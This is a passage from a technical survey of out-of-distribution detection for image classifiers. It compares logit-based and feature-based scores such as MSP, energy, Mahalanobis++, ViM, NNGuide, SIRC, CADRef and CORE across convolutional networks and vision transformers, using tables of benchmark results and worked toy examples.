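| Ambiguous look-alike | 7, 7, 1 | 0.499 | 7 | 7.69 |
| Weak look-alike | 4, −1, −2 | 0.991 | 4 | 4.01 |
| Confident look-alike | 7, 2, 1 | 0.991 | 7 | 7.01 |

The ambiguous look-alike matches two classes equally well, so they split the probability and MSP drops by half. Other scores that depend on how probability is spread over the classes, such as GEN, would also change. The maximum logit stays the same, so it misses this competition between classes. The energy score adds up the evidence for all classes, so it is higher than for the ID image and would rate the ambiguous image as more likely to be ID. This may be one reason why the energy score trails MSP on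 NINCO for most networks.

For the weak look-alike, one class is clearly ahead but all the logits are low, as expected from the short features that Vaze and colleagues observed for unseen classes. The energy score and the maximum logit detect it, but MSP, which doesn't depend on the overall level of the logits, misses it.

A confident look-alike has the same logits as an ID image, so no score based on logits can detect it. Even a class-agnostic distance may detect it, however, if its feature is unusual in a direction that the last layer ignores. Some evidence for this comes from ImageNet-O, which contains only images that a ResNet-50 assigned to a known class with high confidence. In Yang and colleagues' test on ImageNet-O, the nearest-neighbour distance beat the energy score by 14 points, although the energy score usually does better on look-alikes.

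A confident look-alike may also have a feature that is ordinary for the training set as a whole but unusual for its predicted class. Its distance to that class's mean can then help detect it, and so can its deviation within the class's own subspace, which Shin and Kim's method PLUS uses. The relative Mahalanobis distance accepts fewer NINCO images than MSP does, which would fit this case. But FPR95 counts ambiguous and confident images together, so the lower rate doesn't show which kind the distance detected.

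Changing the score can't help detect the remaining look-alikes, whose features coincide with those of a known class, because the network discards what distinguishes them from that class before it produces the feature. In Li and colleagues' study, dogs came close to this case because their features overlapped heavily with those of cats.

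## Does the pattern hold on transformers and under other training?

Wang and colleagues also ran their detectors on three transformers. ViT-B/16 and Swin were pretrained to classify the much larger ImageNet-21K, then trained on ImageNet-1K. DeiT was trained only on ImageNet-1K. Unlike ViT, Swin compares patches within small windows and merges neighbouring patches from layer to layer. The table gives AUROC in percent.

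| Score | ViT-B/16, Textures | ViT-B/16, iNat. | Swin, Textures | Swin, iNat. | DeiT, Textures | DeiT, iNat. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 87.10 | 96.11 | 85.21 | 94.76 | 81.99 | 88.25 |
| Energy score | 93.39 | 98.66 | 82.62 | 95.22 | 77.47 | 78.63 |
| KL matching | 88.76 | 96.88 | 86.89 | 94.77 | 84.89 | 90.54 |
| Residual score | 92.21 | 98.57 | 91.31 | 98.89 | 82.68 | 91.32 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 94.24 | 99.54 | 89.92 | 98.69 | 83.58 | 91.56 |

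On BiT, the residual score leads the energy score by 16.6 points on Textures and trails MSP by 11.2 points on iNaturalist. On ViT-B/16, the energy score beats the residual score on Textures, 93.39% to 92.21%, and the two nearly tie on iNaturalist, at 98.66% and 98.57%. The residual score falls furthest behind on the varied photographs of OpenImage-O, where it trails the energy score by 4.4 points.

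The results differ on the other two transformers, Swin and DeiT. On Swin, the residual beats every output-based score on both datasets. On DeiT, it leads MSP by 0.7 points on Textures and 3.1 on iNaturalist, so its lead is now larger on the plant images. (By FPR95, MSP beats the residual on both datasets for DeiT.) On iNaturalist, the residual beats MSP for all three transformers but loses to it for all three convolutional networks.

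Wang and colleagues noticed that ViT-B/16 is less impressive on Textures than on other datasets. The residual's AUROC is 21.8 points higher with ViT-B/16 than with BiT on iNaturalist, but 5.5 points lower on Textures. They suggest that this is related to local patches. Earlier research had found that a ViT's higher layers preserve spatial location better than a ResNet's, and a texture photograph can contain patches that resemble parts of a known object without showing the object.

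They did not test this hypothesis experimentally. The residual does worse on Textures with each of the three transformers than with any of the three convolutional networks, which supports it. But familiar patches should also make the logits less reliable, yet the energy score does better on Textures with ViT-B/16 than with any of those convolutional networks. Pretraining may have hidden the effect on the logits.

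### What the last layer of ViT-B/16 preserves

Another cause follows from the size of the last layer. ViT-B/16 has 768 feature entries and ImageNet-1K has 1,000 classes. A direction v lies in the null space if wᵢᵀv = 0 for every class i, which makes 1,000 equations for 768 unknowns. If the class weights span the whole feature space, the only solution is v = 0. Trained weights generally do span it, because otherwise all 1,000 weight vectors would have to be at right angles to the same direction. The logits then determine the feature exactly:

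x = (Wᵀ)⁺(l − b)

Even the probabilities are generally enough to recover the features. They determine the logits up to one constant added to all of them, and 1,000 equations can still determine 769 unknowns (the 768 features and that constant).

The last layer of ViT-B/16 therefore discards no information. MSP, the maximum logit and the energy score lose information when they reduce the 1,000 logits to a single number. A simple example is a network with two feature entries, three classes with weights (1,0), (0,1) and (−1,−1), and no constant term.

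| Feature | Logits | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 3, 1, −4 | 0.880 | 3 | 3.13 |
| (3, −4) | 3, −4, 1 | 0.880 | 3 | 3.13 |

The network assigns both images to the first class. If all training images of that class have features close to (3, 1), the second image is clearly unusual. This shows in its logits, where the second and third values are swapped, but all three scores are the same for both images.

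On such a network, class means and a shared covariance computed from the 1,000 logits would give exactly the same Mahalanobis distances as those computed from the features, because the step from features to logits is linear apart from the constant b and loses no information. The calculation only requires replacing the inverse of the covariance with a pseudo-inverse. The Mahalanobis distance's lead over the energy score on ViT-B/16 therefore can't come from information that the logits lack.

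This argument depends on the number of classes as well as the network. A ViT-B/16 trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 has at least 668 null directions. Even without a null space, logit scores can do poorly. Some directions may affect the logits so weakly that ordinary variation hides them, and the energy score does poorly on DeiT, which also has 768 feature entries.

### Different results with the same architecture

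Shin and Kim tested another ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, a small version of Swin. The table gives AUROC in percent on the OpenOOD groups.

| Score | ViT-B/16, near | ViT-B/16, far | Swin-T, near | Swin-T, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 73.52 | 86.04 | 76.75 | 86.30 |
| Energy score | 62.41 | 78.98 | 73.23 | 81.32 |
| GEN | 76.30 | 91.35 | 78.97 | 90.98 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 73.93 | 90.71 | 71.40 | 89.24 |
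| Mahalanobis distance | 79.03 | 92.65 | 75.20 | 91.51 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 79.99 | 92.61 | 78.22 | 92.27 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 79.87 | 93.29 | 78.92 | 93.67 |

On ViT-B/16, the Mahalanobis distance beats MSP by 5.5 points on near-OOD and 6.6 on far-OOD. Even the nearest-neighbour distance does slightly better than MSP on near-OOD. Swin-T is closer to the convolutional pattern, with MSP beating the Mahalanobis distance on near-OOD (76.75% to 75.20%) and losing to it on far-OOD (86.30% to 91.51%). ASH, which had the best near-OOD result on ResNet-50, is close to chance on ViT-B/16 and below chance on Swin-T.

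The energy score gives the clearest sign that architecture isn't decisive. Its mean AUROC over iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O is 96.4% on Wang and colleagues' ViT-B/16 but 79.0% on Shin and Kim's ViT-B/16. The two versions of Textures differ slightly, but hardly enough to explain the 17-point gap. Differences in training are a more likely cause.

### Pretraining on ImageNet-21K

Müller and Hein tested 44 ImageNet networks, including several architectures both with and without ImageNet-21K pretraining. In the next table, the ConvNeXt networks are convolutional and the other three are transformers. The numbers are FPR95 in percent, so lower is better, and "NN" means nearest-neighbour distance.

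| Network | ImageNet-21K | Near: MSP | Near: energy | Near: NN | Far: MSP | Far: energy | Far: NN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | No | 70.0 | 89.0 | 77.5 | 55.7 | 92.2 | 46.2 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Yes | 53.9 | 46.1 | 63.1 | 33.6 | 36.1 | 20.0 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | No | 69.6 | 79.2 | 74.9 | 51.7 | 65.2 | 39.1 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | Yes | 50.8 | 39.0 | 49.9 | 26.9 | 19.4 | 18.6 |
| SwinV2-B | No | 73.9 | 77.8 | 76.0 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 41.0 |
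| SwinV2-B | Yes | 56.0 | 43.1 | 69.8 | 35.1 | 30.4 | 20.2 |
| DeiT3-B | No | 71.8 | 89.5 | 79.6 | 51.6 | 77.4 | 57.2 |
| DeiT3-B | Yes | 67.1 | 60.6 | 63.2 | 48.5 | 50.7 | 24.8 |
| ViT-B/16 (augreg) | No | 77.7 | 78.1 | 83.1 | 55.4 | 47.3 | 53.8 |
| ViT-B/16 (augreg) | Yes | 64.4 | 54.3 | 74.9 | 34.5 | 19.9 | 40.6 |

(The far-OOD figures for ViT-B/16 without pretraining are calculated from its near-OOD and overall means. "Augreg" is a training recipe with carefully chosen augmentation and regularisation.)

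With pretraining, the energy score detects near-OOD images better than the nearest-neighbour distance on all five architectures, while the nearest-neighbour distance detects far-OOD images better on four of them. This pattern, known from older convolutional networks, also appears on transformers. Without pretraining, the nearest-neighbour distance beats the energy score on both near-OOD and far-OOD images on every architecture except ViT-B/16, where it does worse on both.

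MSP is less sensitive to pretraining. It detects near-OOD images better than the nearest-neighbour distance does on eight of the ten networks, and far-OOD images worse on eight of the ten. The weakness of class-agnostic distances on near-OOD images is therefore not specific to convolutional networks.

The near-OOD results may overstate the benefit of pretraining, because the classes in SSB-hard come from ImageNet-21K, and the pretrained networks may have learned them as labeled classes. But pretraining also helps the energy score on NINCO, where its FPR95 falls from 89.4% to 43.0% on ConvNeXt-B and from 72.6% to 38.3% on SwinV2-B. The networks in each pair may also differ in other training details, so pretraining may not explain all of the improvement.

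Training also matters when the convolutional network stays the same. On a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe, the energy score accepted 96.5% of far-OOD images, slightly worse than chance. On a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space, the energy score accepted 33.9%.

### How feature length distorts the Mahalanobis distance

Class-dependent feature scores deviate most from the original pattern. Mahalanobis++ beats MSP, the energy score and the nearest-neighbour distance on both groups for all ten networks in the table. The only exception is the energy score on near-OOD images with the pretrained SwinV2-B. The ordinary Mahalanobis distance is far less reliable. On NINCO, it wrongly accepts 58.2% of images with the same SwinV2-B but only 31.3% with the pretrained augreg ViT-B/16, although SwinV2-B is the more accurate classifier.

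As described earlier, the cause is uneven feature length. Suppose the features of a class have an average length of 10 and point about 0.1 radians away from the class mean. Their sideways deviation (at right angles to the mean) is about 10 × 0.1 = 1. If two OOD features both point 0.3 radians away from the mean, one of length 10 lies about 3 standard deviations to the side, but one of length 3.3 lies only about 1. The short feature also deviates lengthwise, but that is only one direction, compared with hundreds of sideways ones. Once every feature is scaled to length 1, both OOD features lie 3 standard deviations to the side.

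When Müller and Hein doubled the length of NINCO features on SwinV2-B, the detector flagged every OOD image. At half the original length, it accepted all of them, and it still did so when the features shrank to zero. It therefore treated the area around the origin as in-distribution, although no class mean was there.

The shared covariance causes a second problem, because some classes vary more than others. Müller and Hein measured this by averaging the squared relative difference between each class's variance and the shared variance over all directions and classes. Scaling the features to length one lowered this average from 0.26 to 0.12 on SwinV2-B and from 0.24 to 0.15 on DeiT3-B. On the augreg ViT-B/16, it stayed at 0.05.

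These measurements match the detection results. On NINCO, scaling lowers the Mahalanobis distance's FPR95 from 58.2% to 31.3% for SwinV2-B, but raises it from 31.3% to 35.7% for the augreg ViT-B/16, which had little to correct.

Across all 44 networks and five OOD datasets, scaling lowers the mean FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9%. It helps on every network except two augreg ViTs and a ResNet-50, and Mahalanobis++ is the best of the 16 methods on 30 networks. Scaling also fixes many failures on simple artificial images. The ordinary Mahalanobis distance failed 10 of the 17 unit tests on a SwinV2 and 14 on a ViT pretrained with CLIP, while Mahalanobis++ passed all of them on both.

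The experiment also qualifies the previous section's idea that unseen classes produce shorter features. On many of these networks, NINCO images tend to have longer features than ImageNet images. A score that treats a short feature as a sign that an image is OOD may therefore work only on networks trained in a particular way.

### Small changes in fine-tuning

Before this remedy, researchers looked for training settings that suited the ordinary distance. Müller and Hein (2024), in *How to Train Your ViT for OOD Detection*, compared 296 ViTs. Some were trained only on ImageNet-1K, some were first trained on ImageNet-21K, and others started from a pretrained CLIP model.

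The best score depended on the pretraining. With ImageNet-21K, the Mahalanobis distance gave the lowest FPR95 on NINCO, under 30% for the best networks, while the maximum logit gave about 45% to 60%. With ImageNet-1K alone, the Mahalanobis distance could still beat the logit scores. With CLIP, the maximum logit was best.

The fine-tuning learning rate mattered almost as much. For most networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the Mahalanobis distance rejected nearly all the artificial images in the unit tests after fine-tuning at a rate of 0.01. At 0.03, it always accepted at least 30% of them, although some of these networks were among the most accurate. The maximum logit performed almost perfectly on the unit tests at both rates.

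Feature length may explain at least some of these differences. In their newer study, Müller and Hein tested two ViT-B/16 networks fine-tuned from the same type of ImageNet-21K checkpoint, with different learning rates and augmentation. The ordinary Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 of 25.7% on one and 54.2% on the other. Scaling the features lowered the second figure to 38.2%. On a CLIP-based ViT-B/16, scaling lowered FPR95 on NINCO from 57.2% to 35.8%, below the energy score's 44.7%. The 2024 advice to avoid feature scores after CLIP pretraining therefore applies to the unscaled distance.

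### Transformers trained on fewer classes

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores on VGG-13, an older convolutional network trained from scratch, and on a fine-tuned ViT. Their training sets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, and Tiny ImageNet. For each of their CLIP-based groups, they identified the best score and those that statistical tests couldn't distinguish from it. The table lists the scores identified most often.

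| OOD group | VGG-13 | Fine-tuned ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Energy score, maximum logit | No consistent winner |
| Mid | CTM, fDBD, energy score | Kernel PCA reconstruction error |
| Far | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | Residual score, ViM, pNML |

CTM compares a feature's direction with a typical direction for each class, and NNGuide weights a logit score by the image's similarity to nearby training images. The PCA reconstruction error is closely related to the residual, and its kernel version measures distance from a curved surface instead of a flat subspace. pNML is computed from the network's output.

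On the ViT, class-agnostic scores are again among the best for images far from the training data. The number of classes may contribute. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes, so a ViT with 768 feature entries has at least 568 null directions, and with CIFAR-10 it has at least 758. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier didn't test this explanation and point to neural collapse instead.

In neural collapse, a state that networks can approach late in training, the features of each class contract towards the class mean, the means spread out evenly, and the class weights line up with the means. The average mismatch between weights and means, where zero is perfect alignment, was 0.03 to 0.13 for VGG-13 and 0.85 to 1.27 for the ViT, depending on the training set. Scores based on class directions or decision boundaries did better when collapse was strong, while reconstruction errors did better when it was weak.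 If class directions summarise the training features poorly, a score that describes the whole feature distribution has an advantage.

### Classifiers trained on a single visual domain

Strong collapse can also harm detection. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind *CORE*, studied classifiers whose training images all share one visual style, such as tissue slides, satellite images or photographs of rocks. Such a classifier has to handle both unseen classes of the same kind and images from other domains. Standard detectors sometimes accepted more than half of the images from a completely different domain, which should be easy to reject.

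The explanation is how the training features vary. With C classes, the class means differ in at most C − 1 directions. Properties that all training images share, such as the colours of a stained tissue slide, don't help tell the classes apart, so training does little to make the network represent them. If the variation within classes also disappears, nearly all the variance is in those C − 1 directions.

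Yang and colleagues measure this with the effective rank

r = exp(−Σᵢ qᵢ log qᵢ)

where qᵢ is the share of the total variance in direction i. Ten directions with equal variance give an effective rank of 10. On six of their eight datasets, a ResNet-50 with 2,048 feature entries had an effective rank between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of classes. The other two, rocks and household waste, had more varied images within each class and far higher effective ranks.

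They then prove a limit on what the usual scores can detect. If ID and OOD features look alike in the class directions and have only small components in other directions, the nearest-neighbour distance has nearly the same distribution for both. The same holds for MSP and the energy score if the last layer barely responds to those other directions. The Mahalanobis distance should amplify small deviations, but in practice it needs a small constant added to the variances to remain stable, and this constant limits the amplification.

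The theorem limits the absolute difference between two sets of scores, whereas AUROC depends only on their order. If the part of the feature outside the class directions had length 0.001 for every ID image and 0.002 for every OOD image, the two distributions would be almost identical by the theorem's measure, but scoring images by that length alone would give an AUROC of 100%. On the six datasets with strong collapse, this part was longer on average for OOD images than for ID images in 28 of 30 training runs, so the evidence hadn't disappeared completely. Yang and colleagues don't claim that no score could recover it.

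They also tested features from DINOv2, a network trained on varied images without class labels. At the FPR95 threshold, a detector using these features wrongly accepted only 1.09% of images from other domains, but 81.21% of images of unseen classes from the same domain. Features that detect far-OOD images well can therefore be nearly useless for detecting unseen classes from the same domain if the network never learned to separate the classes.

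The proposed remedy is to train the classifier on a second task, reproducing the part of DINOv2's features that doesn't separate the classes. DINOv2 and the extra output are discarded after training. On ResNet-50, this lowered FPR95 on images from other domains by 11.6 points for the Mahalanobis distance and 12.9 for the nearest-neighbour distance, without reducing classification accuracy. Starting from a well-pretrained network isn't enough, because ordinary fine-tuning on a single domain lowers the effective rank again.

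### Predicting the best score for a new backbone

The evidence suggests that a few other checks are more useful than knowing whether a backbone is a transformer. If feature lengths vary widely within and between classes, the ordinary Mahalanobis distance is likely to fail, and scaling the features should help. ImageNet-21K pretraining makes the energy score a much stronger candidate, especially for near-OOD images. If the last layer has more feature entries than classes, the features contain information that no logit score can use. If the effective rank is very low, all the standard scores may miss even distant images.

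Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used such measurements to predict which scores would be competitive. They trained a simple model on eight measures of neural collapse from each VGG-13 network, then applied it to ResNet-18 networks, for which it recommended about eight of the 22 scores. On average, the gap between the best score on this shortlist and the best available score was 55% smaller on near-OOD and 80% smaller on far-OOD than the gap for CTM, the strongest single choice. Part of this advantage comes from taking the best of several scores, but random shortlists of the same size did worse.

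The prediction didn't transfer to 47 ImageNet networks or to fine-tuned ViTs, where a random shortlist did about as well. On those ImageNet networks, Mahalanobis++ was the best score more often than any other, but in only 34% of the comparisons.

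## How do methods combine the two signals?

Nobody knows in advance which OOD images a classifier will receive, and the measurements above don't reliably predict the best score for an ImageNet network. Several methods therefore use features and logits together. They differ in which feature signal they use and how they combine it with the logits.

### Adding the residual to the energy score

Virtual-logit matching (ViM), developed by Wang and colleagues, treats "none of the known classes" as an extra class with its own logit. It works in six steps.

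1. Move the origin of feature space to the point o.
2. Find the principal subspace from the training features.
3. Measure the test image's residual.
4. Multiply the residual by a constant α. The result is the virtual logit l₀.
5. Append l₀ to the logits of the known classes.
6. Apply the softmax to the longer list. The probability of the added class is the ViM score, and a high value suggests OOD.

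The fourth step matters because the softmax exponentiates its inputs, so a residual much smaller than the largest logit would have almost no effect. Wang and colleagues set α from a sample of training images:

α = (sum of the maximum logits) / (sum of the residuals)

The average virtual logit on training images then equals their average maximum logit.

The formula becomes simpler if we write E for the energy score, log Σᵢ exp(lᵢ). The exponentiated class logits then add up to exp(E), and

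ViM(x) = exp(l₀) / (exp(E) + exp(l₀)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(l₀ − E)))

This value rises whenever l₀ − E rises, so ViM ranks images in exactly the same order as

α · Residual(x) − E(x)

For all the talk of an extra class, ViM is a weighted combination of two familiar scores.

The toy classifier from the discussion of textures gives the ID image a maximum logit of 6 and a residual of 0.5. If its training images have similar values, the weight α is 6 / 0.5 = 12.

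| Image | 12 × residual | Energy score | Difference | ViM probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID image | 6 | 6.00 | 0.0 | 0.50 |
| Texture | 48 | 5.01 | 43.0 | 1.00 |
| In-between image | 6 | 3.69 | 2.3 | 0.91 |

Both OOD images score higher than the ID image, but the texture's margin is almost nineteen times the in-between image's. An ID image with a residual of 0.7 instead of 0.5 would score 8.4 − 6.0 = 2.4, slightly more than the in-between image. If residuals vary that much among ID images, the variation can hide the evidence from the logits.

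On BiT, the combination worked well. The table gives AUROC in percent.

| Score | Textures | iNaturalist | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 81.09 | 84.47 | 84.77 | 63.59 |
| Residual score | 97.66 | 76.76 | 80.58 | 81.57 |
| KL matching | 86.92 | 92.95 | 88.96 | 65.68 |
| ViM | 98.92 | 89.30 | 91.54 | 83.87 |

ViM outperforms both the residual score and the energy score, which it combines, on all four datasets. Even on iNaturalist, where the residual does poorly by itself, adding it to the energy score gains 4.8 points. KL matching is 3.7 points better than ViM on that dataset, and at the FPR95 threshold it accepts 33% of the plant images as in-distribution, while ViM accepts 56%. Wang and colleagues list this as a limitation and link it to the plants' small residuals.

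Multiplying α by a larger factor gives the residual more weight, and a smaller factor favours the logits. In tests of a range of factors on BiT and ViT-B/16, it was easy to tune α for one kind of OOD image but hard to improve results on all datasets at once, and the unchanged value was the best choice overall.

That result supports the rule for those two networks, but the rule is not guaranteed to work. A ranking depends on how much each term varies from image to image. α equalises only the averages, and two terms with the same average can vary by very different amounts.

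On a standard ResNet-50, adding the residual introduced the weakness of class-agnostic scores as well as their strength. In the *CORE* experiments, Yang and colleagues found that ViM beat the energy score by 12.0 points on Textures and 16.4 on ImageNet-O but lost to it by 7.2 on SSB-hard, 4.8 on iNaturalist and 1.0 on NINCO. They fitted ViM on about 1% of the training images, but using all of them raised its average over the eight test sets only from 82.4% to 83.0%.

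### Multiplying the energy score by similarity

Park, Jung and Teoh (2023), in *Nearest Neighbor Guidance for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, multiply the two signals. Their method, NNGuide, keeps the features and energy scores of a random 1% of the training images. For a test image it computes

NNGuide(x) = E(x) · G(x)

G(x) = average of E(zⱼ) · cos(zⱼ, x) over the k best matches zⱼ

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two features. The best matches are the k stored images with the largest product of energy score and cosine (k is 10 by default). A low result suggests that the test image is OOD. Because the product includes the stored image's energy score, NNGuide tends to select neighbours that the network classifies confidently, which limits the influence of unusual training images.

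Suppose the toy classifier stores one image per class, (6, 0, 0.5) and (0, 6, 0.5), and uses only the best match. NNGuide then gives the ID image a score of 36.0, the texture 24.9 and the in-between image 15.7. The texture's score is 69% of the ID image's, down from 83% with the energy score alone, and the in-between image's is 44%, down from 62%. NNGuide widens the gap between the ID image and each of the other two, but it flags the in-between image more strongly than the texture, whereas ViM flags the texture more strongly.

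Park and colleagues also prove that images far from the training data must get a low score, but only if the test feature, scaled to length one, is at a distance of at least 2 from every stored feature. Two vectors of length one are that far apart only when they point in exactly opposite directions, so all the stored features would have to point in the same direction. The proof therefore covers no realistic case, and the support for NNGuide comes from its results.

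Park and colleagues found that NNGuide beat both the energy score and the nearest-neighbour distance on all four networks they tried, measured by AUROC averaged over iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O and two scene datasets. Its margin over the better of those two scores was 2.1 points on ResNet-50, 6.0 on MobileNet, 3.1 on ViT-B/16 and 2.8 on RegNet, another convolutional network.

Liu and colleagues, in their 2025 work on feature banks, objected that NNGuide improves on the nearest-neighbour distance for near-OOD images but does worse for far-OOD images. Their ResNet-50 results support this for one pair of datasets. NNGuide raised AUROC from 94.71% to 97.38% on iNaturalist, which they count as near-OOD, and lowered it from 95.42% to 91.72% on Textures. NNGuide still outperformed the energy score on both datasets.

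The later experiments by Yang and colleagues allow a broader check. The next table gives AUROC in percent. The near-OOD set is CIFAR-10 for the two networks trained on CIFAR-100 and SSB-hard for the three trained on ImageNet. "NN" is the nearest-neighbour distance.

| Network | Near: NN | Near: energy | Near: NNGuide | Textures: NN | Textures: energy | Textures: NNGuide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
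| ResNet-18 | 77.1 | 79.2 | 79.5 | 84.7 | 79.4 | 82.2 |
| WideResNet-40-2 | 76.1 | 78.7 | 78.2 | 87.8 | 76.3 | 81.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 49.3 | 70.3 | 70.9 | 92.8 | 84.9 | 91.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 43.4 | 71.5 | 65.6 | 54.6 | 79.4 | 85.0 |
| Swin-B | 72.1 | 79.1 | 77.3 | 90.0 | 81.8 | 91.0 |

On the three convolutional networks, NNGuide loses some of the nearest-neighbour distance's advantage on Textures, between 0.9 and 6.7 points. It loses none on the transformers, but the ViT comparison means little because the nearest-neighbour distance needs far more than 1% of the training images on that model.

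The loss is also specific to textures, since NNGuide beats the nearest-neighbour distance by 11 to 21 points on the other far-OOD sets for ResNet-50. Compared with the energy score, NNGuide gains on Textures with every network but loses 5.9 points on SSB-hard with ViT-B/16 and 1.8 with Swin-B.

### Using the residual only when it is unusual

ViM and NNGuide let the feature signal influence every image's score, including those of ordinary ID images. Xia and Bouganis (2022) argue in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* that this can do harm in practice. A person who relies on a classifier wants to reject both OOD images and ID images that the classifier gets wrong.

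Their example is a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes, with plant images from iNaturalist as the OOD set. The energy score detected the plants better than MSP did, but mainly because it gave misclassified ID images higher scores, closer to those of correctly classified ones. It separated the plants from correctly classified images no better than MSP did. The energy score was therefore worse for someone who wants to accept only correct predictions.

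Class-agnostic feature statistics should be of even less use for finding misclassified images, because they don't measure how strongly the evidence favours one class over another. The solution Xia and Bouganis propose, SIRC (Softmax Information Retaining Combination), uses such a statistic only when its value is unusual for ID data. With MSP as the softmax score, the formula is

SIRC = −(1 − MSP) · (1 + exp(−b(S − a)))

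*S* is a feature statistic that tends to be low on OOD images. Xia and Bouganis use either the negative residual or the sum of the absolute values of the feature's entries. They set *a* to three standard deviations below the mean of *S* on ID data, and *b* to one divided by that standard deviation. The method rejects an image when the combined score is low.

Taking a logarithm shows what the formula does. If the residual lies t standard deviations above its ID mean, then

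log(−SIRC) = log(1 − MSP) + log(1 + exp(t − 3))

and a high value suggests rejection. The second term is only 0.05 for an average residual. It reaches 0.69 at three standard deviations and 3.05 at six, and from there it grows by about 1 with every further standard deviation. An image with an MSP of 0.99 and a residual six standard deviations above average gets about the same score as an image with an MSP of 0.80 and an average residual.

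SIRC behaves like MSP on ordinary images and like a sum on images with very large residuals. If MSP equals 1, however, the score is zero, its highest possible value, whatever the residual. SIRC therefore rejects a texture that the network classifies with near-total confidence only if the residual is extreme.

Xia and Bouganis report that SIRC matched or beat MSP on this combined task across a range of convolutional networks and OOD datasets. They also point out a flaw in multiplying two scores directly, which is how NNGuide combines them. Adding a constant to one score doesn't change how that score ranks images, but it can change how the product ranks them.

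The choice of feature statistic limits where SIRC can work. *CADRef* (Ling and colleagues, 2025) tests whether ID images have longer features than the OOD images in OpenImage-O. Scoring images by feature length gave an AUROC of 74.73% on a ResNet, close to chance on RegNet and DenseNet, and between 9% and 16% on ViT, Swin, ConvNeXt and MaxViT, where OOD images usually had the longer features. The test used Euclidean length, but the sum of absolute entries would probably reverse on many of the same networks, and SIRC would then push scores in the wrong direction. The residual would be the safer choice on those networks.

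### Measuring a feature against its predicted class

The residual does not depend on which class the network predicts. Ling and colleagues instead subtract the predicted class's mean feature from the test image's feature, which gives the image's deviation from a typical member of that class. CARef, the simpler of their two scores, uses the size of this deviation.

CADRef adds information from the logits. It groups the entries of the deviation by whether their sign matches that of the corresponding weight of the predicted class. Entries with matching signs raise the class's logit, and those with opposite signs lower it. CADRef keeps the two groups separate and rescales them using a confidence score such as the energy score.

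Comparing the two versions shows what the added logit information is worth. The table gives AUROC in percent.

| Network | iNaturalist: CARef | iNaturalist: CADRef | Textures: CARef | Textures: CADRef | ImageNet-O: CARef | ImageNet-O: CADRef |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 96.54 | 96.90 | 97.94 | 97.14 | 77.66 | 68.38 |
| RegNet | 93.07 | 95.31 | 97.26 | 97.20 | 81.38 | 78.15 |
| DenseNet-201 | 92.94 | 95.41 | 96.43 | 96.39 | 80.08 | 74.27 |
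| ViT-B/16 | 94.07 | 93.81 | 89.28 | 89.59 | 78.31 | 78.12 |
| Swin-B | 93.57 | 93.77 | 88.74 | 89.08 | 78.57 | 78.76 |

On the three convolutional networks, CADRef gains up to 2.5 points on the iNaturalist plants but loses 3.2 to 9.3 points on ImageNet-O, whose images were chosen because a network classified them confidently. The combination therefore misses some of the images that the logits miss. Results on Textures hardly change, because the deviation from the class mean already detects those images. On the two transformers, no difference exceeds 0.4 points, so nearly all of CADRef's performance there comes from the features.

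CADRef's performance also depends on which confidence score it uses. Ling and colleagues found that MSP made it worse, while the maximum logit performed much like the energy score and GEN. At high values of MSP, the deviations that lower the predicted class's logit overlapped between ID and OOD images, so rescaling the deviations couldn't separate the two groups. Ling and colleagues also used SSB-hard and NINCO in extra experiments on the logit part, but they left both datasets out of their averages for whole networks. We can therefore learn little from those averages about images that closely resemble a known class.

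*GAFD-CC* (2025), which proposes a rival method, criticises CADRef for sorting the deviation by the weights of a single class. An image of a real dog usually raises the logits of similar breeds too, so a high top logit with all the others nearly equal can suggest that the image is out-of-distribution. CADRef's sorting step can't use this pattern because it ignores the other classes' weights.

### A residual direction for each class

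CORE, the method Yang and colleagues propose, also relies on the predicted class's weight vector. It splits the feature x into the part along that vector, w, and the part at right angles to it:

x = x∥ + x⊥, where x∥ = (wᵀx / ‖w‖²) w

This x⊥ is perpendicular to only one class's weights, so it differs from the null-space part, which is perpendicular to all of them. It also differs from the residual outside the principal subspace. In a ResNet-50 with 2,048 feature entries, x⊥ lies in a 2,047-dimensional subspace.

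Yang and colleagues found that for ID images of the same class, x⊥ tends to point in a similar direction. They average x⊥ over the training images of each class c and scale the result to length one, which gives a direction m_c. For a test image with predicted class c, the membership score is

cos(x⊥, m_c)

A low value suggests that the image doesn't belong to the class. On ImageNet, about 13 training images per class are enough to estimate the directions, because averages take far fewer images to estimate than the covariance matrices used in the Mahalanobis distance.

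CORE adds this score to the energy score. An energy score might range from 5 to 30 and a cosine only from −1 to 1, so CORE first standardises each by subtracting its mean on ID training data and dividing by its standard deviation. Unlike ViM's α, this step equalises the spread of the two terms. Without it, the average AUROC drops by 2.8 points. Changing the weight of either score from 0.5 to anything between 0.3 and 0.7 lowers AUROC by at most 0.8 points.

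ViM measures the length of an image's residual and ignores its direction, while the membership score measures direction and ignores length. In the toy classifier, if training images of the first class resemble (6, 0, 0.5), the class's residual direction is (0, 0, 1). The texture (5, 0, 4) has an x⊥ of (0, 0, 4), which points the same way, so it gets a perfect membership score of 1 despite its large residual. An exact match is unlikely in a space with thousands of dimensions, but a score that ignores length can still miss an image whose residual is unusual only because it is too long.

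The next table gives each network's average AUROC over eight OOD datasets, for each score alone and for the two combined. "Gain" is CORE's AUROC minus that of the better single score. The last two columns give the correlation between the energy and membership scores among ID images and among OOD images, with the OOD correlation averaged over the datasets.

| Network | Energy only | Membership only | CORE | Gain | Correlation, ID | Correlation, OOD |
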